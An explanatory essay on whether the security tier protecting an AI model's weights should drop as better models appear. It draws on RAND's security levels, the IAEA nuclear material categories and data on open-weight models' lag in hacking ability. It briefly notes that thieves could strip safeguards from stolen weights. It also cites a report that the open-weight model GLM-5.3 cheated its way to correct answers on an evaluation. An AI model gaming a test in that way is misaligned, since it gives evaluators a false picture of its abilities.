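# Should the security tier of an AI model's weights fall as better models appear?

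## How model weights are sorted into security tiers, and why old models raise a question

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them until they "represent a model's knowledge", as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others, including Anthropic, keep the weights on servers they control, so customers can send requests to the model but can't download it.

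A company that keeps its model weights closed has to protect them from theft, but not every model justifies the same expense. Companies and governments therefore sort weights into security tiers, which are levels of protection defined by the kind of attacker each should stop. These attackers range from a hobbyist at the lowest tier to a well-funded foreign intelligence service at the highest.

States sort nuclear material in a similar way, and the category of a given quantity of plutonium does not fall as weapons technology advances. AI models are harder to place because newer models soon surpass them, while the harm a thief could do with them may stay the same or grow. Company policies and laws differ on whether a surpassed model's tier should fall.

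### Why a theft is final

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, starts from the point that a leading model's weights are far more expensive to make than to use. Making them takes the equivalent of one specialised chip running for thousands of years (the work is spread over thousands of chips), a huge body of training data and many unpublished techniques. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which many engineers know and which may be possible to work out from the weights themselves. The thief also needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

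A stolen copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which helps a defender notice or block a theft in progress but does not help afterwards. Wiping one stolen copy leaves any others intact, and the developer cannot withdraw or update them. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned the accounts of customers it caught misusing its models, but the company has no equivalent measure against somebody who runs a stolen model on their own machines. Such a person could also remove the refusals and limits trained into the model as safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, adds that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now push companies towards caution.

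How often this has happened is unclear. The same assessment found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both can be true if a leak by someone who already had access does not count as theft. Thefts may also have stayed secret, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

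Someone who steals a model's weights today will still have them in five years, and can combine them with whatever software and techniques exist by then. A developer who reduces the protection on an old model is therefore betting that a theft would do little harm both now and in later years. If that bet turns out to be wrong, restoring the old protection won't undo the theft.

### RAND's five security levels

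Most later work uses RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as its reference tiers. Each level matches one class of attacker, which RAND describes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
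| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
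| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND makes a weaker claim about the highest security level than about the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers that level covers, or most of them at SL2 and SL4. At SL5, it requires only that one could plausibly claim the system thwarts most of the operations that level covers.

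To decide which defences each level should require, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. Defences against a method then went into the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use it. The experts rated eight methods infeasible for everyone below the state-backed classes, so a company could reach SL3 without defending against them.

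The required measures quickly become expensive as the levels rise. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3 even authorised staff work through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and the company runs a programme against disloyal insiders. SL4 requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system, and RAND warns that this level involves significantly greater sacrifices in productivity and convenience. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when in production use, and in 2024 RAND judged that this level could not yet be achieved. These burdens are the practical reason to move an old model down a level.

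The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So saying that a model "needs SL4" gives a fairly precise idea of the attacker but a much less precise idea of the defences required. The lists of defences also go out of date. RAND's feasibility ratings describe attackers as they were in 2024, and RAND expected some of the ratings to change substantially. A model that stays at SL3 for several years will probably need new defences to remain there, so keeping its tier unchanged also costs money.

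### What others have built on the levels

AI developers now cite RAND's levels in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, quotes one that sets security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could give a certain degree of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reviewers call this wording vague, and the criticism is somewhat justified because, according to a footnote in the policy, the developer adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures.

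Most of the newer work concerns SL5, the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a security standard for AI data centres that aim to reach that level. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the White House to coordinate defence, intelligence, commerce and energy agencies so that SL5 becomes an available option within two to three years. If SL5 protection takes years to prepare, a developer has to start before a model turns out to need it.

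RAND has extended the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines five "insight security levels" and matches them to the same five classes of attacker. Insights are harder to guard because an engineer can give one away in a conversation, and the report lists 44 attack methods, up from 38 for weights. The two scales are separate, so a company might hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

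Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also offer the closest thing in RAND's scheme to a theory of ageing. They list "shelf life" as a property of an insight, meaning how long it gives its owner an edge. This depends on whether the technique stays relevant as the field moves and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, and the researchers expect shelf life to inform how much an organisation spends on protection. They add that a stolen training method can improve every later generation of the thief's models, whereas a stolen weight file gives only an immediate, usable capability. On this account, a particular model should lose its competitive value faster than a good method does, though its capability does not necessarily go away.

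### What RAND leaves open

Neither of RAND's reports specifies which models belong at which level. Nevo and colleagues write that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". The levels help a security team judge which attackers a given set of measures is likely to stop, but the company or government decides which attackers to defend against. In the 2026 work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe their scheme for insights as conditional and leave organisations to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

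RAND also gives no rule for changing a model's level over time, but two remarks in *Securing AI Model Weights* bear on the question. The first is RAND's definition of a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models "at the time of their development". Under this wording, a model that was once a frontier model remains one. People more often use "the frontier" to mean the most capable models at a given time, and in that sense a model drops out when better ones arrive. RAND's wording is only weak evidence, though, because it defines the scope of a study and was probably not meant as a policy on old models.

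RAND also observes that once a developer has made a model publicly available, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. This is the one clear case in which protection can stop, and the reason is that the public has access to that model, not that a better one has appeared elsewhere.

### Three things that can age at different speeds

People who say an old model "matters less" may have any of three quantities in mind. Misuse potential is the harm a thief could do with the weights, given current tools and defences. Strategic value is the advantage a state or company gains from holding a model its rivals cannot match. Marginal uplift is how much a stolen model adds to what the thief could already get, for instance from published models.

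Suppose a locksmith owns a master key that opens most of the front doors in a town. The key's misuse potential is the burglary it makes possible. Its strategic value is the business the locksmith wins because no competitor has one. Its marginal uplift for a particular burglar is the number of additional doors it would let him open.

Now let a competitor cut a better master key and lock it in a safe. The first locksmith's advantage is gone, and the burglar who steals the older key gets into exactly as many houses as before. If a hardware shop starts selling copies of the older key, the theft adds almost nothing, although the houses are no safer. Only when the householders change their locks does the misuse potential itself go down. (It can go up too, if somebody works out that the key also opens the bank.)

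It is easy to confuse the same three quantities when writing about AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary who steals weights could erase years of technological advantage, and could also strip out the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely. Both dangers are real when a leading model appears. The advantage shrinks each time a rival builds a stronger model. The danger of an unrestricted copy shrinks when defences improve, and the theft itself matters less once an equivalent is free to download.

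That last change can come sooner for some abilities than for others. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats two strong ones, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot is describing its own product, but if the claim holds, a thief who wanted a model for that task would gain little by stealing either of those closed models. The comparison doesn't cover their other abilities.

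### Two rules and one old model

A fixed rule sets the tier by what the model can do, regardless of other models, while a relative rule sets it by comparing the model with others.

Heron, an invented example, was the most capable model in the world when its developer finished it two years ago. Tests showed that it could coach a biology graduate through steps they would otherwise get wrong in making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer put it at SL3. Four rivals have since built stronger models, all closed. Nobody has published an open-weight model that comes near Heron on the pathogen task.

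A fixed rule usually uses a capability threshold, a stated dangerous ability that triggers stronger protection once a model has it or may have it. Heron had the ability two years ago and still has it, so it stays at SL3. Under a relative rule that reserves SL3 for the frontier, Heron drops to SL2 because it now ranks fifth. RAND did not design SL2 to stop criminal syndicates or the developer's own staff.

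The relative rule correctly reflects the collapse in Heron's strategic value. But the four stronger models are no use to the thief, because their owners keep them behind safeguards and monitoring. If he steals Heron, he gets the pathogen coaching without either. Stealing it is as useful to him as it was on the day of release, and perhaps more so, because people have had two years to learn how to get better results from models like it.

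A different relative rule would compare Heron only with published models. For now, it agrees with the fixed rule and keeps Heron at SL3. Once somebody releases an open-weight model that coaches biology graduates as well as Heron does, the relative rule would let Heron's tier fall, while the fixed rule would still make the developer pay for SL3 to keep criminals from getting a capability they could already download. That looks wasteful, provided the published model really is as good at the dangerous task. RAND's remark about publication does not settle this, because it covers copies of the published model and Heron is a different model. Somebody would have to show, with the tools available at the time, that the two are equivalent at that task.

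Mistakes in that judgement are also easier to correct in one direction than the other. If the developer keeps Heron at SL3 for too long, it wastes money and inconveniences its engineers, but it can correct the mistake at any time. If it moves Heron down too soon and a thief takes the file, raising the tier again won't secure the stolen copy. Keeping every model at its original tier permanently would avoid that risk, but the cost would grow with each model the developer retires. Heron's developer therefore has to decide whether a tier can ever safely come down, and on what evidence.

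## Plutonium and the international categories of nuclear material

Governments have sorted plutonium and uranium into security categories since the 1970s, so they have decades of experience with the question that Heron's developer faces. Many of them follow recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) dates the first version to March 1972. The IAEA reissued it in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, and the fifth revision, published in 2011, is still current. The recommendations are not binding by themselves, but some countries include them in their regulations and many agreements between states refer to them.

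### The table in Revision 5

The category depends on what the material is and how much of it there is. For uranium, what matters most is enrichment. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3 to 5 per cent for ordinary power reactors, or above 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and it becomes much easier to misuse once somebody has separated it chemically from the used fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces the Revision 5 table in its export rules, as the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*. These are its lines for material that is not strongly radioactive:

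| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Less than 5 kg, more than 1 kg | 1 kg or less, more than 15 g |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | – | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg, more than 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched above natural, below 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

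Category I is the strictest, so the numbering runs the opposite way from RAND's levels. Three kilograms of separated plutonium is in Category I, because the threshold for plutonium is 2 kg. The same weight of uranium enriched to 93 per cent contains about 2.8 kg of uranium-235, which puts it in Category II, between the 1 kg and 5 kg thresholds. The uranium gets a lower category because a bomb needs much more of it than of plutonium. If the uranium were enriched to 4 per cent, 3 kg would fall below the lowest category in the table, and the recommendation would be only "prudent management practice".

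Each category has its own security measures. Under the 1989 revision of the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, Category I material has to stay inside an inner area. Only people the operator has already found trustworthy, and visitors they escort, may enter. The IAEA also asked states to keep reviewing the threat, and warned that its recommended measures reflected the security equipment of the day and would need updating. So the fences, alarms and guards are supposed to change as attackers change, while the material's category stays the same. Likewise, the measures protecting a model that stays at SL3 are supposed to change as attackers do.

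### Why age and better weapons leave the category alone

Plutonium-239, the isotope that weapons makers want, has a half-life of about 24,100 years. A 3 kg stock of it loses a little over 4 g in fifty years and takes about 14,000 years to fall below the 2 kg line. Uranium-235 lasts far longer, with a half-life of about 700 million years.

Plutonium from power reactors decays somewhat faster, because it is a mixture of isotopes. *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*, a paper by Bragin, Carlson and Leslie from Australia's nuclear safeguards office, gives typical compositions. In used fuel from a common type of reactor, nearly 13 per cent of the plutonium is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years. After 14 years, 3 kg of this mixture would still contain about 2.8 kg of plutonium and would remain in Category I.

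Better weapons make no difference either. A bomb of the simple design that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 was no less destructive after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful in 1952. The IAEA's stated concern in 1989 was that a theft could let "a technically competent group" build an explosive device. Such a group could build only a crude bomb or none, so the quality of the American or Russian arsenal is irrelevant to it. Heron's stronger rivals are irrelevant to a thief for the same reason.

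Progress could in principle make the categories stricter. If bomb makers learned to manage with less material, there would be a case for lowering the 2 kg and 5 kg thresholds. States keep their weapon designs secret, which slows that learning among thieves, and both thresholds are the same in Revision 5 as they were in 1989.

The IAEA also sorts material for a separate purpose, safeguards, which are inspections to check that a state is not diverting civil material into weapons. In this work, its staff use the term "strategic value". Bragin and colleagues define it as a relative measure of how useful a material is to somebody who wants to make nuclear explosives. This is close to misuse potential and is easy to confuse with an advantage over rivals, but it does not depend on who holds the material or what others have. The highest class, "direct-use" material, covers anything that can go into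 a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The class determines how quickly inspectors aim to detect a diversion, which is within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

Plutonium counts as direct-use material unless it is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238. Bragin and colleagues estimate that making weapons from reactor-grade plutonium would take three to ten times as long as making them from highly enriched uranium. The IAEA still treats reactor-grade plutonium like weapons-grade plutonium because, in theory, any grade could make a nuclear explosive, although the yield might be unpredictable.

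### How a category comes down

The easiest way to reach a lower category is to keep less material in one place. An operator who moves half of the 3 kg of plutonium to another site has two Category II lots instead of one Category I lot. The total is the same, but thieves now have two targets. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues want states to hold smaller stocks at fewer sites instead. Their paper, *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, came nearly a decade after Revision 5, and they complain that no revision of INFCIRC/225 has ever raised the subject.

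Dilution can lower the category further. If an operator mixes 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is Category I, with about 325 kg of natural uranium, the result is about 337 kg at 4 per cent, which is Category III and suitable for a power reactor. This process is called down-blending. Under a 1993 agreement with the United States, often called Megatons to Megawatts, Russia used it to turn 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into about 14,400 tonnes of reactor fuel. American power stations bought the fuel, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. By the usual estimate, the weapons uranium had been enough for about 20,000 warheads.

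Down-blending does not destroy the uranium-235, and a state with enrichment plants could concentrate it again. By Bragin and colleagues' figures, enriching natural uranium to 3.6 per cent takes about 64 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent, so a state starting at 3.6 per cent would have most of the work already done. But a criminal group has no enrichment plant, so the dilution is close to permanent for the thieves the categories are mainly meant to stop.

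Plutonium is harder to dilute in a way that lasts. Manufacturers mix it with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, but Bunn and colleagues point out that separating the plutonium from fresh MOX is a chemical process, far simpler than enriching uranium. The table has no less strict row for plutonium in this form. The protection that dilution gives therefore depends on how hard it would be for a thief to reverse.

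Use in a reactor can raise or lower the category of nuclear fuel. Fresh power-reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent is Category III at most. After use it contains plutonium, and Revision 5 puts it in Category II, although states may choose a different category based on their own circumstances. Fuel that started in Category I or II, such as the highly enriched fuel of some research reactors, may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) per hour at one metre, because radiation at that level would injure a thief who came near it.

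This reduction ends on its own as the fuel's radiation decays. In old fuel, most of the penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. A fuel element that gives off 4 gray per hour at one metre today will give off 2 after thirty years and 1 after sixty, at which point it returns to its original category. Bragin and colleagues raise the same problem for safeguards, asking whether inspections should become stricter once used fuel has cooled enough to be easier to divert.

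Safeguards can also end completely. Under the standard inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, they end when the IAEA determines that the state has consumed the material or diluted it until it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity of concern, or that the material has become practicably irrecoverable. Traces of plutonium in waste melted into glass are a typical candidate for the last of these. Whether material is practicably irrecoverable depends on the available technology, so a cheaper recovery method could make an old judgement wrong.

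None of these changes depends on what other states possess. An inspector could work out the category of a batch of material by measuring its mass, isotopic composition and radiation level, without knowing whether anyone else had better material or bombs.

### Objections to the table

According to a footnote in the 1989 preface, a number of states wanted the table reviewed "as soon as possible", and in any case before a treaty conference due in 1992. In 1998 specialists were still asking whether the table should change, mainly because they thought it dealt poorly with materials that contain plutonium. Revision 5, published in 2011, left the table unchanged.

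One complaint about the categories is that plutonium metal falls in the same category as plutonium mixed into reactor fuel, though the metal is much easier to turn into a bomb. The US Department of Energy takes chemical form into account in its own system. Bunn and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the chance to save money on guards would give operators a reason to convert their stocks into forms that are harder to use in a bomb. But they think it could go too far, and they reject proposals in the United States to guard fresh MOX no more strictly than low-enriched uranium. They say states have discussed grading by form at length without reaching a clear consensus.

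Bragin and colleagues also suggest possible refinements to the safeguards classes, including separate classes for weapons-grade, ordinary reactor-grade and heavily used plutonium. They worry that a finer scheme could become rigid. Sharp lines already produce some odd results. For example, 60 kg of uranium is Category I if enriched to 20 per cent but Category II if enriched to 19.9 per cent.

The reduction for irradiated fuel looks like the weakest part of the system. A whole-body dose of 4 to 5 gray kills about half the people who receive it without treatment, usually over several weeks. At the threshold, a thief who spent half an hour one metre from the fuel would absorb half a gray. He would absorb more if he handled it closely, but he could probably still complete the theft. Somebody who expected to die anyway might not care about the dose. In its plan for Revision 5, the IAEA (2024) lists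 the changing terrorist threat and worries about "self-protection" among its reasons for the revision.

Revision 5 kept the 1 gray threshold and added a caution. If a state's threat assessment includes an adversary willing to carry out the theft, the state should consider lowering the category only where the radiation would disable the thief before he finished. Bunn and colleagues say that almost any threat assessment would include such an adversary, and they want the next revision to advise against the reduction in most cases. The rest of the table is based on physical properties, but this reduction also depends on a guess about how thieves behave, which has become less plausible over time.

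IAEA members are now drafting a sixth revision, and the table seems likely to survive it. Lackner describes the official plan as modest. The gaps she lists in it include computer security, insider threats and inconsistent definitions, but not the categories. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, sets five priorities, and the categories are not among them either. All member states have to agree to any change, and the same table appears in the international convention on protecting nuclear material. The table has therefore lasted partly because of the physics and partly because it would be hard to renegotiate.

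### Where the comparison with weights fails

A theft of plutonium leaves a shortage that an operator who keeps careful accounts will find, and in 1989 the IAEA made locating and recovering missing material one of the aims of a state's protection system. A theft of weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage to find, and recovering a stolen copy is no remedy because the thief may have made others. The thief also gets the whole model at once, so the kilogram thresholds in the nuclear categories have no equivalent for weights, and he can run it for as many accomplices as his computers can serve. This suggests that a theft of weights is harder to contain than a theft of plutonium.

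Weights don't decay, and they can't be diluted the way enriched uranium can be mixed with natural uranium. The nearest equivalent to this down-blending would be removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but that change is much less certain to last. Deleting every copy would meet the IAEA's "consumed" condition, but only if no copy had already left the developer's control.

The danger of a given lot of plutonium also stays roughly constant, because it comes from the nucleus and a city cannot be made resistant to a nuclear explosion. A model's effects depend on things outside the weight file, such as the thief's tools and the public's vaccines, and these change. A 1990 isotope measurement of uranium is still a good guide today, but a two-year-old test of a model's abilities may overstate or understate its current danger. That plutonium keeps its category is therefore not enough to show that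 a model should.

The nuclear table doesn't need to account for plutonium held elsewhere, because plutonium is scarce and gets used up. If 3 kg went missing in one country, 3 kg in another would be just as worth stealing, since thieves could build more with both. A second copy of the same information, however, adds very little. The table therefore offers no guidance on what to do with Heron once someone publishes an equally capable model. It is a better guide while the stronger models stay closed.

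## What a model loses as it ages, and what it keeps

A model's strategic value, marginal uplift and misuse potential all change after its release, so nobody can assign its weights to a security tier by measuring the file alone, whereas an inspector can classify a batch of plutonium that way. A simple formula for each of the three shows how much they can diverge.

### Three formulas and a worked example

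Suppose a test scores every model on one dangerous task, such as breaking into computer networks. Let *C(t)* be a model's score *t* months after its developer finished it, when a skilled user gets as much out of it as anyone can at that time. The original weights stay the same, but *C* can rise as people find better prompts, give the model tools, write better software to run it or train it a little further. Researchers call this elicitation.

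*R(t)* is the score of the best model a rival holds, *A(t)* is the score of the best model the thief can already obtain, and *D(t)* is the highest score that current defences can withstand.

$$\text{Strategic value: } S(t) = C(t) - R(t)$$

$$\text{Marginal uplift: } U(t) = \max(0,\ C(t) - A(t))$$

$$\text{Misuse potential: } M(t) = \max(0,\ C(t) - D(t))$$

A negative *S* means a rival has pulled ahead. The other two quantities cannot fall below zero, because a thief ignores a stolen model worse than the one he has, and an attack that fails does no harm.

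The theft adds harm in proportion to the smaller of *U* and *M*. Without the stolen model, the thief can do damage in proportion to *A* − *D*, or none if the defences withstand *A*. With it, he can do damage in proportion to *C* − *D*. If his old model already beat the defences, he gains *C* − *A*, which is *U*. If it did not, part of the improvement only brings him level with the defences, and he gains the remaining *C* − *D*, which is *M*.

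Heron, the invented model, scores 100 on hacking ability when its developer finishes it, against 96 for the best rival and 84 for the best open-weight model. The rivals gain 2 points a month, and open-weight models stay six months behind them. Heron gains half a point a month from better elicitation. Existing defences can withstand a model that scores 90.

| Month | Heron | Best rival | Best open-weight model | Strategic value | Marginal uplift | Misuse potential if defences stay the same | Misuse potential if defences gain 1 point a month |
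|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 103 | 108 | 96 | −5 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| 12 | 106 | 120 | 108 | −14 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 18 | 109 | 132 | 120 | −23 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 24 | 112 | 144 | 132 | −32 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Heron loses its lead in the third month, and open-weight models overtake it in the eleventh. If defences don't improve, Heron's misuse potential more than doubles over the two years. If they improve by a point a month, it reaches zero at month 20. With unchanged defences, a theft on the day of release adds 10 points of harm, a theft at month 6 adds 7, and a theft at month 12 adds none. Hackers are more dangerous at month 12 than at release, but open-weight models already let them do everything Heron would.

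Suppose Heron has the same scores for pathogen coaching and, as before, nobody publishes an open-weight model that comes near it, so the best open-weight model stays at 84. Heron's strategic value still falls to −32 by month 24, but its marginal uplift rises from 16 to 28, and a theft then adds 22 points of harm, up from 10 at release. A thief gets both abilities in one file, so the developer has to protect Heron because of its pathogen coaching even when its hacking ability is no longer worth stealing.

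*A* also differs from thief to thief. A criminal group may have only open-weight models, or a subscription to a closed model whose safeguards it must bypass. A state whose own companies build strong models starts from a higher *A*, so Heron's uplift reaches zero sooner for its spies than for the criminals. The case for guarding an old model against a foreign intelligence service could therefore lapse before the case for guarding it against criminals.

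The invented numbers simplify the problem. Real harm doesn't grow by equal amounts with each point on a test, and a model a few points short of a threshold may be useless for the task.

### How quickly the lead goes

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI found that, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had measured a gap of about three months and 7 points. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

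Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by looking backwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between their releases. By this method GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 on another general index matched GPT-5.4's. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. A lag of four months therefore does not mean that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model four months from now. When closed models have just made a jump, the backward measure is a poor guide to how long open-weight models will take to catch up.

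In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking alone and found it was 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from exercises a data analyst might manage to problems for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at every level of difficulty. The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

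AISI gives several caveats for these numbers. It has only a few simulated networks, so it treats the 7-month figure as weaker evidence than the 4-month one. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. The tests cover hacking, and AISI says the results can't be extended to other abilities. The results also don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

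Other measurements of hacking ability give similar figures. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave the newest figure, placing Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

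| Source | Abilities tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

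The hacking lag is somewhat longer than the general one, and it isn't clear whether it is still shrinking, because the July and October figures come from different tests. If the lag stays near six months, a rule that compares models with published ones would let a hacking-related tier lapse within a year of release. The table doesn't cover biology.

Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. The analysis adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap if the people running them use open-weight models through outside hosting companies that serve degraded versions.

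GLM-5.3 shows how much the estimated lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic asked models to build working attacks on the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, this would mean that an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of them, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months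 earlier.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a financial motive to warn people off open ones. The programmer jyn points this out in *a year to fix security*, but thinks the warning is right. Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised in training helped in about 80 per cent of the successful bug-finding runs it examined. It had seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation can raise the scores of both open and closed models.

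Government testers have mostly found that the best open-weight models are clearly worse at hacking than the best closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. By November the company Vals had found a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing the magazine WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the goals in two simulated break-ins and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder break-in, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI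 model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21.

A lead over other closed models can disappear even faster. AISI runs a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. GPT-5.5 had also finished it by May, so Anthropic was the only company whose model had done so for about a month. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result, though a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

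AISI built harder networks in response. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest network, a simulated research company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December AISI reported that both Astra models had taken control of it in every completed run. A typical run by the newer model cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Mythos Preview had become an ordinary strong model in eight months, though it could still break into a small, weakly defended company network.

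### Better results from the same weights

The worked example gave Heron half a point a month from elicitation. Real gains come unevenly, and some of them are large.

On 3 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the model at 62.7 per cent with the standard harness it uses for every company's models. A harness is the software that feeds a model information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI announced the higher figure at the launch.

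The weights were the same on both runs, so the whole difference of 37 points came from the software around them. The scores show how far one test can understate what a weight file is capable of. A developer who tested Heron two years ago with a plain harness measured only what Heron could do with that harness. A thief can attach a better harness, including one that didn't exist at the time of the test. The scores don't directly measure danger, because the puzzles don't involve weapons or hacking, and they don't show a gain over time, because both runs took place on the same day.

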